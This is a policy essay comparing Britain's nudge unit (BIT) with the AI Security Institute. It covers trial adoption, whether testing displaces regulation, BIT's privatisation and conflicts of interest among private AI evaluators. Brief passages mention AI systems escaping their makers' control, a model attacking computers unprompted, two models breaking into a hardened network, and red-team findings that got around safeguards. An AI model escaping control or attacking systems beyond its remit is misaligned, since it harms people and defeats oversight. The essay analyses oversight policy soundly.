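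In *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, Collins suggests, cynically by his own account, that running trials is "cool" while putting the results into practice is dull. This is probably partly right, but it doesn't explain why cities adopted two-thirds of the changes to existing letters, which are at least as dull as new ones.

The cities improved the outcomes they cared about by an average of about 0.9 percentage points, but they would have gained 2.7 if they had adopted every effective nudge, assuming the effects lasted. A strict count of adoptions, however, misses some of the trials' influence. After 22% of the trials, cities told the researchers that they had used a similar nudge elsewhere or gone on to run their own trials. One department dropped its text reminders about hearings but sent similar texts about citations.

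BIT's early preference for quick wins looks wiser in this light. HMRC was already sending millions of reminders in which it could use a better sentence. But the preference also steered BIT away from problems where the government had no existing letter to improve.

### What developers do with a finding

When AISI finds a flaw before a model's release, the developer can fix it, delay the launch or release the model anyway. Experience with city letters suggests that developers will be quickest to fix flaws whose fixes fit work they already do. They have teams that update filters and retrain safeguards, and a new way around a filter gives those teams another example to use. But if AISI finds that a model attacks computers nobody asked it to attack, the developer may have to retrain the model or postpone a launch that its sales staff have promised to customers.

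OpenAI's September 2025 account of its work with the two institutes fits this pattern. The American centre found flaws in an OpenAI agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. AISI sent more than a dozen reports on safeguards against biological misuse, which according to OpenAI led to changes in its product, enforcement and filters. These are good results from voluntary testing, but OpenAI chose which examples to describe, and a company is unlikely to publicise reports it ignored.

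The British government's count of "dozens" of vulnerabilities, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri repeat, is less informative because it doesn't show how many were fixed. Testers now take much longer to get around safeguards, but developers might have improved them without AISI, since criminals and ordinary users were also finding flaws.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. The public never sees the version of a closed model that AISI tested, so nobody else can compare it with the released version. An independent researcher could try the original attack on the released model, but only if AISI published the method, which would help attackers if the fix had failed.

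AISI could publish an adoption rate without revealing any methods. It would need to record each serious flaw it reports, retest the released model, and publish the totals. If it reported 40 flaws in a year, for example, it might announce that developers fixed 30 before release and that 25 of those repairs still worked three months later. DellaVigna and colleagues could do their study only because BIT opened its records and the cities answered their questions. AISI is in a better position because it can check many of the repairs itself.

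There is little public evidence that AISI's findings have delayed a launch. AISI last tested GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the model's launch, which may have left time to adjust a filter but hardly enough to retrain a model. The most drastic response of 2026, Anthropic's withdrawal of access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, followed the export control directive, which had legal force. This resembles what the city employees said about priorities, since a directive makes a problem a chief executive's top priority and another test report may not.

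AI developers have more reason to act on findings than the cities did, so it would be a mistake to apply the cities' 27% to them. A city that shelved an effective postcard lost some revenue, and probably nobody noticed. If a developer ignores a serious flaw, criminals may exploit it, and AISI can publish its findings after the launch.

### The charge against nudge units

*The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) makes the best-known case that nudging has distracted governments from stronger policy. Chater and Loewenstein had both spent much of their careers on the kind of research they criticise, and both had advised BIT. They use "i-frame" to mean treating a social problem as a matter of individual behaviour, such as overeating or wasting electricity. Nudges mostly belong to this frame. The "s-frame" places the problem in the system of rules and institutions around those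 individuals, and the remedies are taxes, regulation and new infrastructure.

They argue first that even a successful nudge may achieve little. When Swiss power companies put customers on a greener and more expensive tariff unless they opted out, over 85% of individual customers stayed on it for years. But the country's power stations didn't immediately produce more green electricity. The companies mostly reallocated the existing supply, so other customers got less of it.

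Chater and Loewenstein's more serious claim is that nudges weaken support for measures that would work better. People find it hard to keep two explanations of a problem in mind at once, and they tend to treat responsibility as a fixed quantity, so the more they blame individuals, the less they blame the system. Someone who has taken one step may also feel that the problem is already being dealt with. Chater and Loewenstein cite research finding that American farmers who had adapted to climate change were less supportive of government climate policy.

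Chater and Loewenstein also describe effects inside government. Nudges take up some of the limited time ministers and officials have, and the fashion for randomised trials favours whatever a trial can test. A tax office can send different letters to different people, but a country can rarely try a new pension system on a random half of its citizens. They quote a researcher who could easily get officials to test letters on thousands of taxpayers, but got only "strenuous smiles" when he suggested rethinking the policy.

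Finally, they point out that companies have long promoted individual remedies while lobbying against taxes and regulation. They worry that well-meaning researchers have accidentally helped these companies, but they don't accuse nudge units of working for them.

### Offering a nudge alongside a tax

Their most direct evidence is a set of six experiments that Loewenstein and two colleagues published in 2019. In the first, 201 people considered a carbon tax of $40 a ton. When the tax was the only option, 70% supported it. When they could also support a nudge that would put households on a renewable energy plan by default, support for the tax fell to 55%, even though they could choose both.

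The effect was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment with 800 people. Support fell from 72% to 63%, and from 46% to 38% when the description emphasised the cost to households, but neither fall was statistically significant on its own. A third experiment, with 802 people, tested whether respondents disliked choosing two policies. Offering the green energy nudge cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%. A nudge about retirement savings had no effect, which suggests that people saw the energy nudge as a substitute for the tax.

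The order of the questions also affected support for the carbon tax. In one experiment, 61% supported the tax if they considered it first, compared with 43% if they considered the nudge first. Among graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy, the figures were 76% and 59%.

The last experiment tested a remedy. Support for the tax was 70% when it came first and 60% when the nudge came first, but it rose to 72% if the researchers added a sentence explaining how little the nudge would achieve. The explanation barely affected support for the nudge itself. Much of the drop in support for the tax seems to have come from false hope about the nudge.

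These results are good evidence that a mild remedy can reduce survey respondents' support for a strong one. But the respondents made hypothetical choices in a few minutes, with no party, newspaper or lobbyist trying to persuade them. A minister deciding on a carbon tax would think about the next election and the price of petrol, and might not consider the nudge unit's work at all.

### Replies and later tests

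Hallsworth, who had worked on the tax letters and was still at BIT, denied that nudge units had ever meant to replace traditional policy. Chater and Loewenstein had quoted a talk in which David Cameron, before becoming prime minister, said behavioural economics could achieve what "all the bullying and all the information and all the badgering" could not. Hallsworth replied by quoting a government document from about six months later, which helped to shape BIT. It said that behavioural science "powerfully complements and improves conventional policy tools". He also gave an example from obesity policy, where behavioural evidence supported changing the system. He and others had used it to persuade officials that exercise alone wouldn't work, because cues in people's surroundings made them overeat.

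Hallsworth also thought the line between the two frames was too blurred to be useful. Richard Thaler agreed, and in *Nudging is being framed* (Thaler, 2023) he complained that Chater and Loewenstein ignored politics, which matters because changing the system requires laws. *The real world of policymaking*, another reply, asks whether anyone really believes that Britain and the US have no carbon tax because the oil company BP took an interest in personal carbon footprints. The US passed a large climate law in 2022 while behavioural scientists were still studying individuals. Britain likewise introduced a levy on sugary drinks in 2018 while BIT was working on nudges.

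Hallsworth and Thaler had careers and reputations invested in nudging, as Chater and Loewenstein once had. Their examples show that nudges don't make strong policy impossible, but Chater and Loewenstein hadn't claimed that they do. It is harder to know whether more such laws would have passed without nudge units, because no one can observe a Britain that never had BIT.

Later experiments have produced mixed results. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues argue in *Costly Distractions* that individual and systemic remedies compete for limited attention. In their experiments, people who had just read about individual remedies proposed more remedies of that kind and held individuals more responsible. By contrast, Sparkman, Attari and Weber found in *Moderating spillover* (2021) that reflecting on one's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy, and did so only when the policy's costs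 appeared to fall on individuals rather than industry. That may help explain the 2019 results, since many people assume they will end up paying a carbon tax.

*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) tested in Iran and Australia whether seeing individual remedies weakens support for systemic ones. In the second experiment, some of the 625 Australians rated eight individual remedies, others rated eight systemic ones, and a control group took a science quiz. Support for government climate policy was about the same in all three groups. Australians who said they came across more individual remedies in daily life supported such policies slightly less, but this is only a correlation.

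Ghasemi also worked on a longer study, reported in Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026), that surveyed almost 2,800 Australians between 2021 and 2024. People who did more for the climate at home also supported more climate policy. But when someone's efforts increased one year, their support for policy did not change the next. An effect that appears within minutes in a survey may therefore fade long before people vote.

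All of these studies measured the opinions of the public or, in one case, of policy graduates. There is much less evidence about what governments did, which is what the criticism of nudge units concerns.

### Promises of law in Britain and America

AI testing could have the same side effect. A minister who faces questions about dangerous models can point to AISI, and that answer will sound convincing because AISI does good work. The argument about trials also applies. AISI can test one model at a time for a particular ability, but no such test can measure the danger of several companies racing to release models before they are ready. If governments wait for test results before they act, they may neglect problems that tests can't measure.

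| Date | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Government asks developers to publish safety policies; AISI begins | Executive order requires developers to report some information |
| July 2024 | New Labour government says it will seek to legislate on the most powerful models | |
| January 2025 | Researchers still expect a bill | President Trump revokes the order |
| July 2025 | Government tells Parliament that existing regulators should oversee most AI | |
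| September 2026 | Prime minister promises work on principles and standards | Trump asks developers to join a voluntary safety pact |
| October 2026 | AISI says it is not trying to impose requirements; ministers plan smaller legal changes | |

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) encouraged but did not require developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. In 2024, Labour's election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, and the King's Speech repeated the aim more vaguely that July. The following January, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) still referred to a "forthcoming" bill on frontier AI. Nearly two years later, AISI still had no legal power over developers.

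In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the prime minister committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for the most capable AI systems. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a package of measures. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) said these included "tweaks to legislation" and new arrangements for responding to incidents. The same day, the AI Security Institute set out its plan to develop best practice with the industry. It warned that AI had outpaced several of the methods developers use to manage risk, and that some dangers now arise while a model is still in development, but stressed that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

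That sentence alone proves little, because AISI depends on developers' goodwill and officials don't usually announce new laws before ministers do. It is more notable that AISI described a growing danger that existing practice wasn't controlling, and offered more voluntary practice as the remedy. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute that month as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

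The US has retreated further from binding rules. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By November, according to ABC News, the administration hadn't said how it would check compliance. CAISI could do this, but not easily in its weakened state.

The companies in Chater and Loewenstein's examples promoted weak remedies and lobbied against strong ones. AI developers' behaviour only partly matches this strategy. A company that asks for more funding for government testers, as OpenAI has, may want competent testers or may prefer testing to a statute. Telling which would require looking at what the same company says about proposed laws.

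### Did testing take the place of law?

If testing reduced the demand for laws, places with strong testing bodies should tend to have weaker rules, other things being equal. Britain fits this prediction, with a well-funded institute and no statute. The US federal government doesn't fit, because it has a weak testing body and relies on a voluntary agreement. The EU has both a binding law and an office that can evaluate models. California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025 without a testing body like AISI. There is no clear pattern across these four cases, which also differ in many other ways.

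The British government might have dropped or delayed its AI bill even if AISI had never existed, since other causes could explain the missing bill just as well. Ministers want AI companies to invest in the country, and a law that annoyed those companies might also have annoyed Washington. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* mentions geopolitics as a complication, along with developers knowing much more about their models than governments do.

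The same think tank says there is major uncertainty about how best to evaluate future systems, and so about which binding requirements the country needs. That argument could support either side. If it is right, AISI's work brings a sensible law closer. But models change every few months, and a government that waits until testing is a settled science may wait for ever. Parliament could legislate before then, requiring developers to give testers access and to report serious incidents, and leave the technical standards until later.

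### The case that testing leads to rules

The AI Security Institute (AISI) presents its work as a foundation for regulation. It describes its purpose as research "to enable advanced AI governance", and wants to shape policy around the world. In its October plan, it says that best practice could later inform formal technical standards. ABC News describes a good precedent in American road safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls with dummies inside, publish the results and set national safety standards. Few people would say that crash tests have distracted anyone from regulating cars. However, the road safety agency has legal authority to set those standards, which AISI lacks.

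Voluntary commitments on AI have sometimes come before law. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) records that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies. Four more joined later, and twelve had published policies by the time of the update. California's 2025 law then made large developers publish similar frameworks. The voluntary policies probably made this easier, because legislators could require what companies had already shown they could do. If so, they gave the same advantage that an existing letter did in the cities.

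The letter from de Zoete and Burnikell that Burnham read to MPs is the clearest British example of the testers' views reaching a prime minister. But he launched his four principles, which are not law, the day after it arrived, so the letter may have supported a decision he had already made. If AISI's findings lead to regulation, ministers will still have to give someone the job of putting them into practice, a step city governments often missed.

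### Evidence that would separate the two

Government records would be the most direct evidence. If ministers or officials wrote that AISI's testing made a bill less urgent, it would be hard to deny that testing displaced regulation. Early drafts of a bill that used AISI's results to decide which models to cover would support the opposite view. Public speeches are weaker evidence, because a minister who has shelved a bill for other reasons may still mention AISI as a consolation.

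Researchers could also track how the government responds to alarming reports. They could start with AISI's 1 December report on two OpenAI models that broke into a hardened network, because both sides can predict the response before anyone knows it. If such findings help make the case for rules, a consultation or draft bill that cites them should appear within a year or so. If testing is a substitute for rules, the government is more likely to give AISI more money and issue more best-practice guidance. One report won't be enough to show which view is right, but a pattern should be visible after ten.

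The carbon tax experiments would be fairly easy to adapt. Researchers could tell a random half of participants that a government institute already tests many powerful AI models voluntarily, then ask everyone whether they support a law requiring safety checks for such models. They would need almost 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 60% to 50%. The House of Commons has 650 members, so even a survey that every MP answered would be a little too small. Civil servants who work on technology policy would be easier to recruit in large numbers and are closer to the decision than the public.

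Researchers could tell another group that AISI's testing is voluntary and that AISI lost early access to some American models in September 2026. In the 2019 experiments, support for the tax recovered once people learned how little the nudge would do. If support for an AI law recovered in the same way, AISI could reduce the risk of displacement by stating in every report what its tests can't do and what it can't require.

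## Partial privatisation and private evaluators

Private firms will probably do much of the AI testing that laws and voluntary agreements call for, because state bodies have too few staff to do it all. The British government made a similar shift in 2014, when it turned BIT from a team of civil servants into a company. But BIT sold advice, whereas a private AI evaluator is often paid to assess its own customer's systems.

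### Leaving Whitehall

By 2013 departments, companies and foreign governments wanted more help than a small team in the Cabinet Office could give. David Halpern told BBC News that "staff retention" was also a major motive for the partial privatisation, since a company could ignore civil service pay grades and award bonuses (*'Nudge unit' sold off to charity and employees*).

On 1 May 2013, the government opened a competition to find BIT a commercial partner. The Cabinet Office's *Government launches competition to find a commercial partner* presented BIT as the first policy unit to leave central government and said its staff had driven the process. The partner could take up to half of the company, which would start with guaranteed government work, according to the Institute for Government's *Institute responds to decision to 'mutualise' the Behavioural Insights Team* (2013).

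Nesta, the innovation charity, won, and the company began work on 5 February 2014. BBC News reported that the government, Nesta and the employees would each own a third, but the government and Nesta took about 30% each. Sixteen psychologists and economists moved to Nesta's headquarters in central London, with Halpern as chief executive.

The Cabinet Office's *'Nudge Unit' forming mutual joint venture* (2014) promised that BIT would keep working for the department at the same level. A framework agreement would let any British public body hire the team directly. BIT could also work for charities and foreign governments, and for businesses if the project had a social purpose.

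The Cabinet Office now part-owned the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), had representatives on its board and was, in BIT's words, its "first and principal client". It wanted low prices as a customer, but gained as an owner when other public bodies bought more. This conflict was fairly mild, because a 30% owner gets back at most 30p in profit for every pound it overpays.

### A price the government would not disclose

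Nesta provided £1.9 million in finance and services, according to The Independent's *Whitehall sells pioneering ‘Nudge Unit’ for £2m*. The Cabinet Office at first refused to disclose the price, citing commercial confidentiality. It disclosed the figure after the National Audit Office, which expects ministers to publish the details of such sales, raised concerns. Even then, it was unclear how much of the £1.9 million was cash.

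The refusal was hard to defend, because five months earlier the National Audit Office had published the equivalent figure for a previous spin-out. MyCSP, which administers civil service pensions, left government in 2012. *Spinning-out MyCSP as a mutual joint venture* (2013) reported that MyCSP's private partner had offered cash and services worth £15.5 million for a 40% stake.

At that price, all of MyCSP was worth about £39 million. If Nesta's £1.9 million bought 30% of BIT, all of BIT was worth about £6.3 million. The gap is not surprising, because MyCSP had seven years of pension work ahead of it, while BIT's main asset was its 16 staff, who could resign.

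### Ministers, unions and the risk to skills

Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, argued that companies owned and led by their employees outperform their competitors, and that the government's stake would give it a share of any success. BIT was also a test case for moving civil servants to the private sector. According to The Independent, ministers hoped to eventually transfer as many as one in six.

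Civil service unions called the idea "backdoor privatisation". The Public and Commercial Services union said there was "nothing mutual, co-operative, or employee-led about the scheme", and its poll found that only 16% of civil servants were interested in exploring becoming a mutual, according to Daily Research News Online. The poll suggests that few other civil servants wanted to follow BIT, but it is weak evidence about BIT's own staff, who could expect better pay and a share of the company.

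The unions were right that the government's stake might not last, as it was sold within eight years. But the buyer, Nesta, was a charity that began with £250 million of National Lottery money, and the Office for National Statistics still counts the trust that holds Nesta's endowment as part of the public sector. BIT therefore moved less far from the state than the word "privatisation" suggests.

Tom Gash of the Institute for Government thought it understandable that the team wanted to share its expertise, but warned that the government had paid to build these skills and might lose access to them if it couldn't compete with other governments and businesses. He also feared that BIT's approach would be "out of sight and out of mind" once the team had left.

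### What the state got for its share

BIT grew from 16 people to about 250 by the end of 2021, with an annual turnover of more than £20 million. That December, Nesta bought the 70% of the company that it did not already own for £15.4 million. Dividing £15.4 million by 0.7 gives a value of £22 million for the whole company. The Behavioural Insights Team published the breakdown:

| Seller | Share of BIT | Cash received |
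|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | 30% | £6.6 million |
| Employee benefits trust | 27.5% | £6.05 million |
| Individual shareholders | 12.5% | £2.75 million |

If BIT was worth £6.3 million in 2014, its value had risen about three and a half times, or roughly 17% a year. The employees' trust and the individual shareholders together received £8.8 million, more than the state did, though the state had founded the team and paid its first salaries. But most of BIT's growth came after it left government, so its staff had a reasonable claim to much of the gain.

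The £6.6 million does not include what public bodies paid BIT for its work. *Behavioural Insights Ltd*, an unofficial compilation of contract data, lists 74 public contracts between 2014 and 2024, worth £31.9 million in total. About £19 million of this dates from 2021 or earlier, nearly three times what the state received for its shares. The largest early contract in a companion list, *Behavioural Insights Team Ltd*, was with the Cabinet Office itself, for £5.2 million of consulting and research, enough to fund the original team for a decade.

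These totals are only a rough guide to spending. Some entries are frameworks, which set a ceiling on what a public body may spend, and the list has no contracts for 2016. The payments bought work that departments would otherwise have done themselves or gone without. To tell whether taxpayers gained, an auditor would need to compare what departments actually paid with the cost of doing the same work in-house, then add the sale price and any dividends.

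### Skills lost and skills copied

Gash's warning was only partly right. The government could still hire BIT, and departments such as HMRC built their own teams. This was fairly easy because BIT's methods were public and mostly relied on letters and records that the departments already owned.

But the government was still paying BIT ten years later. In 2024 the energy department listed a £1.8 million framework for behavioural science, and the Cabinet Office paid £18,719 for a study connected with a pilot of mobile phones for VIPs. Hiring BIT for such a small job may have been cheaper than keeping a specialist on the payroll. It may also mean that the department that created BIT no longer had anyone free to do the work.

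Michael Sanders, BIT's first chief scientist, recalls Halpern often saying that it would not be a bad outcome if BIT went out of business because everyone else could do the work perfectly well. In *The end of an area for evidence-based government*, Sanders (2024) also calls Halpern "a terrible case study" for people who want to copy BIT, because nobody can replicate him. If Sanders is right, a department could learn BIT's methods and still lack some of what it lost in 2014.

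### Did selling services change the work?

The range of BIT's work changed. Its projects in 2024–25 included work on mosquito nets in Nigeria and Uganda, school dropout in Morocco, and advice to the Abu Dhabi government's behavioural science group. A unit inside the Cabinet Office would have had little reason to do any of these. But BIT had also followed its sponsors' priorities before 2014, when a steering board chose its subjects.

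Trials may also have become a smaller part of the work. BIT had run more than 700 by December 2021, which suggests that its pace rose only from nearly 60 a year in its first seven years to nearly 70 a year afterwards, while its staff grew much faster. The company may have been doing more consultancy without trials, or its trials may have become larger and harder to run.

Consultancy income doesn't easily pay for research that no client has ordered. When Nesta bought BIT, Nesta's chief executive, Ravi Gurumurthy, wrote on the charity's website that its endowment could support exploratory research, while BIT's consulting would bring in revenue to reinvest. He thought too much innovation suffered from pressure to "jump straight into solutions". He was describing innovation in general, but the same pressure is likely in a consultancy with salaries to pay. Being a company also gave BIT its own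 money, though, and it spent some of that on studying officials' biases.

There is less evidence about how the spin-out affected publication. Government clients could still refuse to approve it, and BIT gained private clients who might also want to withhold results. The most reassuring evidence is the complete records of BIT's North American office, which always belonged to a company. But its city partners got its advice free, so the records are little evidence of what happens when clients pay. A fair test would compare trials from before and after 2014, and client-funded trials with those BIT funded itself, but nobody appears to have done this.

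### BIT as a business

Nesta's accounts show a company that has recovered from a poor year but become smaller.

| | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| BIT's income | £22.3 million | £24.9 million |
| Costs of Nesta's trading subsidiaries, mostly BIT | £23.2 million | £23.0 million |
| BIT's full-time-equivalent staff | 222 | 200 |
| BIT's value at the end of the year | £17.5 million | £18.3 million |

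BIT probably lost a little under £1 million in the first year and made a little under £2 million in the second. Its income per employee rose from about £101,000 to £124,000. Nesta cut its valuation of BIT by £4.4 million in the first year, partly because of staff turnover, then raised it by £0.8 million after BIT won new contracts. The valuations are Nesta's own estimates, based on the cash it expects BIT to bring in rather than on any offer to buy the company.

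Governments are still important customers of BIT. The Charity Commission's *Financial history NESTA* records that the whole Nesta group earned £15.2 million from government contracts in 2024–25. If all of it went to BIT, governments supplied about three-fifths of BIT's income.

Halpern stepped down in 2024. The company has since shortened its formal name to BIT, which he has suggested could stand for "Behaviour, Innovation and Testing", according to Nesta.

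### Turning AISI into a company

Spinning out AISI would repeat BIT's history most directly. Neither the British nor the American government appears to have proposed this for its AI testers, and both have moved them closer to the head of government. But AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that spun out BIT, and one of the arguments for that spin-out, that a company could pay staff more, still applies.

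AISI would find it harder than BIT did to attract suitable customers. BIT could sell to ministries, councils, charities and foreign governments, and by 2021 it had worked with governments in more than 50 countries. Only a few developers build the most advanced models, and they have the most use for AISI's tests. If AISI charged them, the companies it was supposed to check would pay its wages. If the government remained the only customer, turning AISI into a company would bring in little new income, and ministers could raise salaries without doing so.

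A company can also be sold. Within eight years of spinning out BIT, the government no longer owned any of it. This did little harm because BIT's methods were mostly public. Selling AISI would be riskier because its staff know how to break the safeguards of leading models and work on matters of national security. Ministers could keep a veto over any sale, but a company that needs permission to choose its owners and many of its customers has lost much of the freedom that justified spinning out BIT.

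Lost skills would also be harder to rebuild. HMRC could hire a few behavioural scientists and test its own letters. A department that wanted to replace AISI would need scarce specialists, expensive computing and agreements with developers.

### Hiring outside testers

Developers are already hiring outside testers. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that there were many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

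The White House has encouraged the same approach. The voluntary accord it released on 29 September 2026 calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check that the controls work. A board committee at each company is to oversee the findings and the response. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do these assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest.

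Desai describes how an assessment could mislead customers without anyone lying. A developer hires a firm to examine its safety controls, and they agree on a narrow scope. The firm keeps to that scope and writes a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The firm may even have helped design the controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but the gaps in the accord are real.

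Governments can hire private testers too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that some uses of AI, especially in critical infrastructure, will need British firms that can test models to a high standard, and that AISI could help set the requirements. Paying such a firm to test a system the government plans to use is the closest AI equivalent to a department hiring BIT. The government has good reason to want an honest answer about that system, although ministers may not want bad news about a project they have already announced.

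### When testers change jobs

Expertise can leave a state body even if the body is never sold, because people change jobs. Sanders joined BIT in 2012 for three months and stayed for seven years. He then became the founding chief executive of What Works for Children's Social Care, one of Britain's What Works centres. The move took a senior scientist who knew how to run trials from BIT to another part of public life.

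The evidence on AI testers consists mostly of individual departures, such as Geoffrey Irving's from AISI and Chris Fall's from the American centre. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name Apollo Research and Faculty AI among the firms in the industry around AISI, but this doesn't mean that former AISI staff founded them. A good account of this route would need figures on where people go after leaving AISI.

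AISI and private testers could both benefit when staff move between them. Because anyone can use Inspect, a former AISI employee can start at a new firm with familiar tools, and an experienced private tester can join AISI without learning a new system. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect this shared training to give British firms an advantage.

The risk is greatest when someone moves from a state tester to a developer. An AISI employee who hopes to work for a company soon has a reason to test its model less strictly, and one who has already moved knows which attacks AISI is likely to try. BIT's staff could also leave to work for a client, but knowing how BIT tested a tax letter would not have helped anyone evade tax.

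A long ban on such moves would make it harder for AISI to recruit, since few specialists would give up their next job for a civil service salary. AISI could instead take people off tests of a company as soon as they start discussing a job there, and publish yearly totals of where its staff go.

### Officially recognised evaluators

Governments increasingly want a market of private evaluators. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If audits become mandatory, somebody will have to decide which evaluators' audits meet the requirement.

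Britain has set out the most ambitious plans for the AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems and reports on how far people can trust them. The government's 2025 roadmap aims to make the work more professional and includes an £11 million fund for new assurance technology. The government calculated that the British industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support.

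The industry now adds a little over £1 billion a year to the economy. If the forecast uses the same measure, the industry would have to grow by about 80% a year for five years to reach it. A government that hopes for such growth also has a reason to keep the industry's customers happy, including the companies being tested.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing and certification bodies in many fields, could certify AI assurance firms that meet AISI's requirements. Buyers would then have a list of competent suppliers. But accreditation works best when experts agree on what a good test looks like. Without that agreement, it could make a weak test look stronger than it is. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build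 tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

The AICPA, the professional institute for American accountants, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, have announced something similar without waiting for a law. Their joint service combines a standard audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents, and repeats the tests every quarter. Frequent testing makes sense for products that change so quickly. However, the developer chooses whether to buy the service, and a high price could exclude small companies, a problem that Desai also raises.

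### A clearinghouse to choose the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and supervise them. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, and the clearinghouse would choose the auditor for each audit. Auditors would have less reason to please developers, because developers could not reward them with the next job.

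The main weakness is that joining would be optional, so a developer with a troubling model could stay out and hire a friendlier firm. Congress could address this by making membership a condition of selling AI to the government, or by requiring it for the most powerful models.

Private evaluation could also be subject to political control. The federation proposes private auditors under federal oversight partly because, it argues, two recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would be part of the same government, and an administration that can tell the American AI centre what to publish might also try to influence which auditor tests a favoured company. Assigning auditors by lottery and publishing every draw would make this harder.

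In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A developer sued over a harmful product might cite its accredited auditor's report as proof that it had been careful. If courts accepted this defence, a lenient audit would be worth more to the developer than a strict one.

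### Why it matters who pays

Johnson (2026) writes in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to protect humans from AI* that evaluators audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that create them. BIT's clients also paid for tests of their own work, and they too preferred good news. But if BIT had told HMRC that a useless letter worked, HMRC would have collected less tax than it expected, and so would have borne much of the cost of the mistake itself.

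A developer can profit when an evaluator mistakenly passes its AI system. It can launch on time and reassure its customers, while much of the harm from an undetected flaw may fall on other people. The developer could still face lawsuits or a damaged reputation, but these consequences come later and are uncertain.

The conflict is much weaker when a developer hires testers for private advice. A developer that wants to find its flaws before criminals do gains nothing from a flattering report. The conflict is stronger when the same report is also meant to convince regulators or the public, because the developer then wants testers who will tell it about flaws privately but still reassure outsiders.

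Developers can also hire several evaluators and publish only the most favourable report. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that any honest evaluator has a 30% chance of missing. If the developer hires three evaluators who work independently, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If one does, the developer can publish that evaluator's report and keep the others private, which would falsely reassure the public even though every evaluator was honest.

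Pollution auditing provides good evidence that payment rules matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year randomised trial published in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

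The trial tested these rules together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Methods for measuring pollution are also more settled than methods for testing whether an AI model is dangerous. But the auditors in Gujarat had the same basic problem as a private AI evaluator, and the rules that helped there would be fairly easy to adapt.

| Rule | What it would make harder | What could still go wrong |
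|---|---|---|
| Fix the fee before the test, whatever the result | Paying more for a pass | The evaluator may hope for repeat work |
| Let a neutral body assign evaluators | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | The developer may restrict access |
| Pay evaluators from a common fund | Threatening to withhold payment | Developers may lobby to keep the fund small |
| Ban evaluators from advising companies they test | Evaluators approving their own designs | Individual staff may hope for a job with the developer |
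| Register every test at the start | Hiding unfavourable reports | The test may be too narrow |
| Recheck a random sample of tests | Careless or lenient testing | The checker may lack skill or access |

A common fund would work best if developers had to pay into it every year, in proportion to their size. If they paid for each test, they could save money by having fewer tests, and evaluators could earn more by running unnecessary ones.

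Rechecking requires skilled testers who don't sell their services to developers. AISI could do this in Britain if it got the same version of the model as the private evaluator and enough time to repeat the work. The more testing the government leaves to private firms, the more it will need a public body that can tell when one of them has done a bad job.
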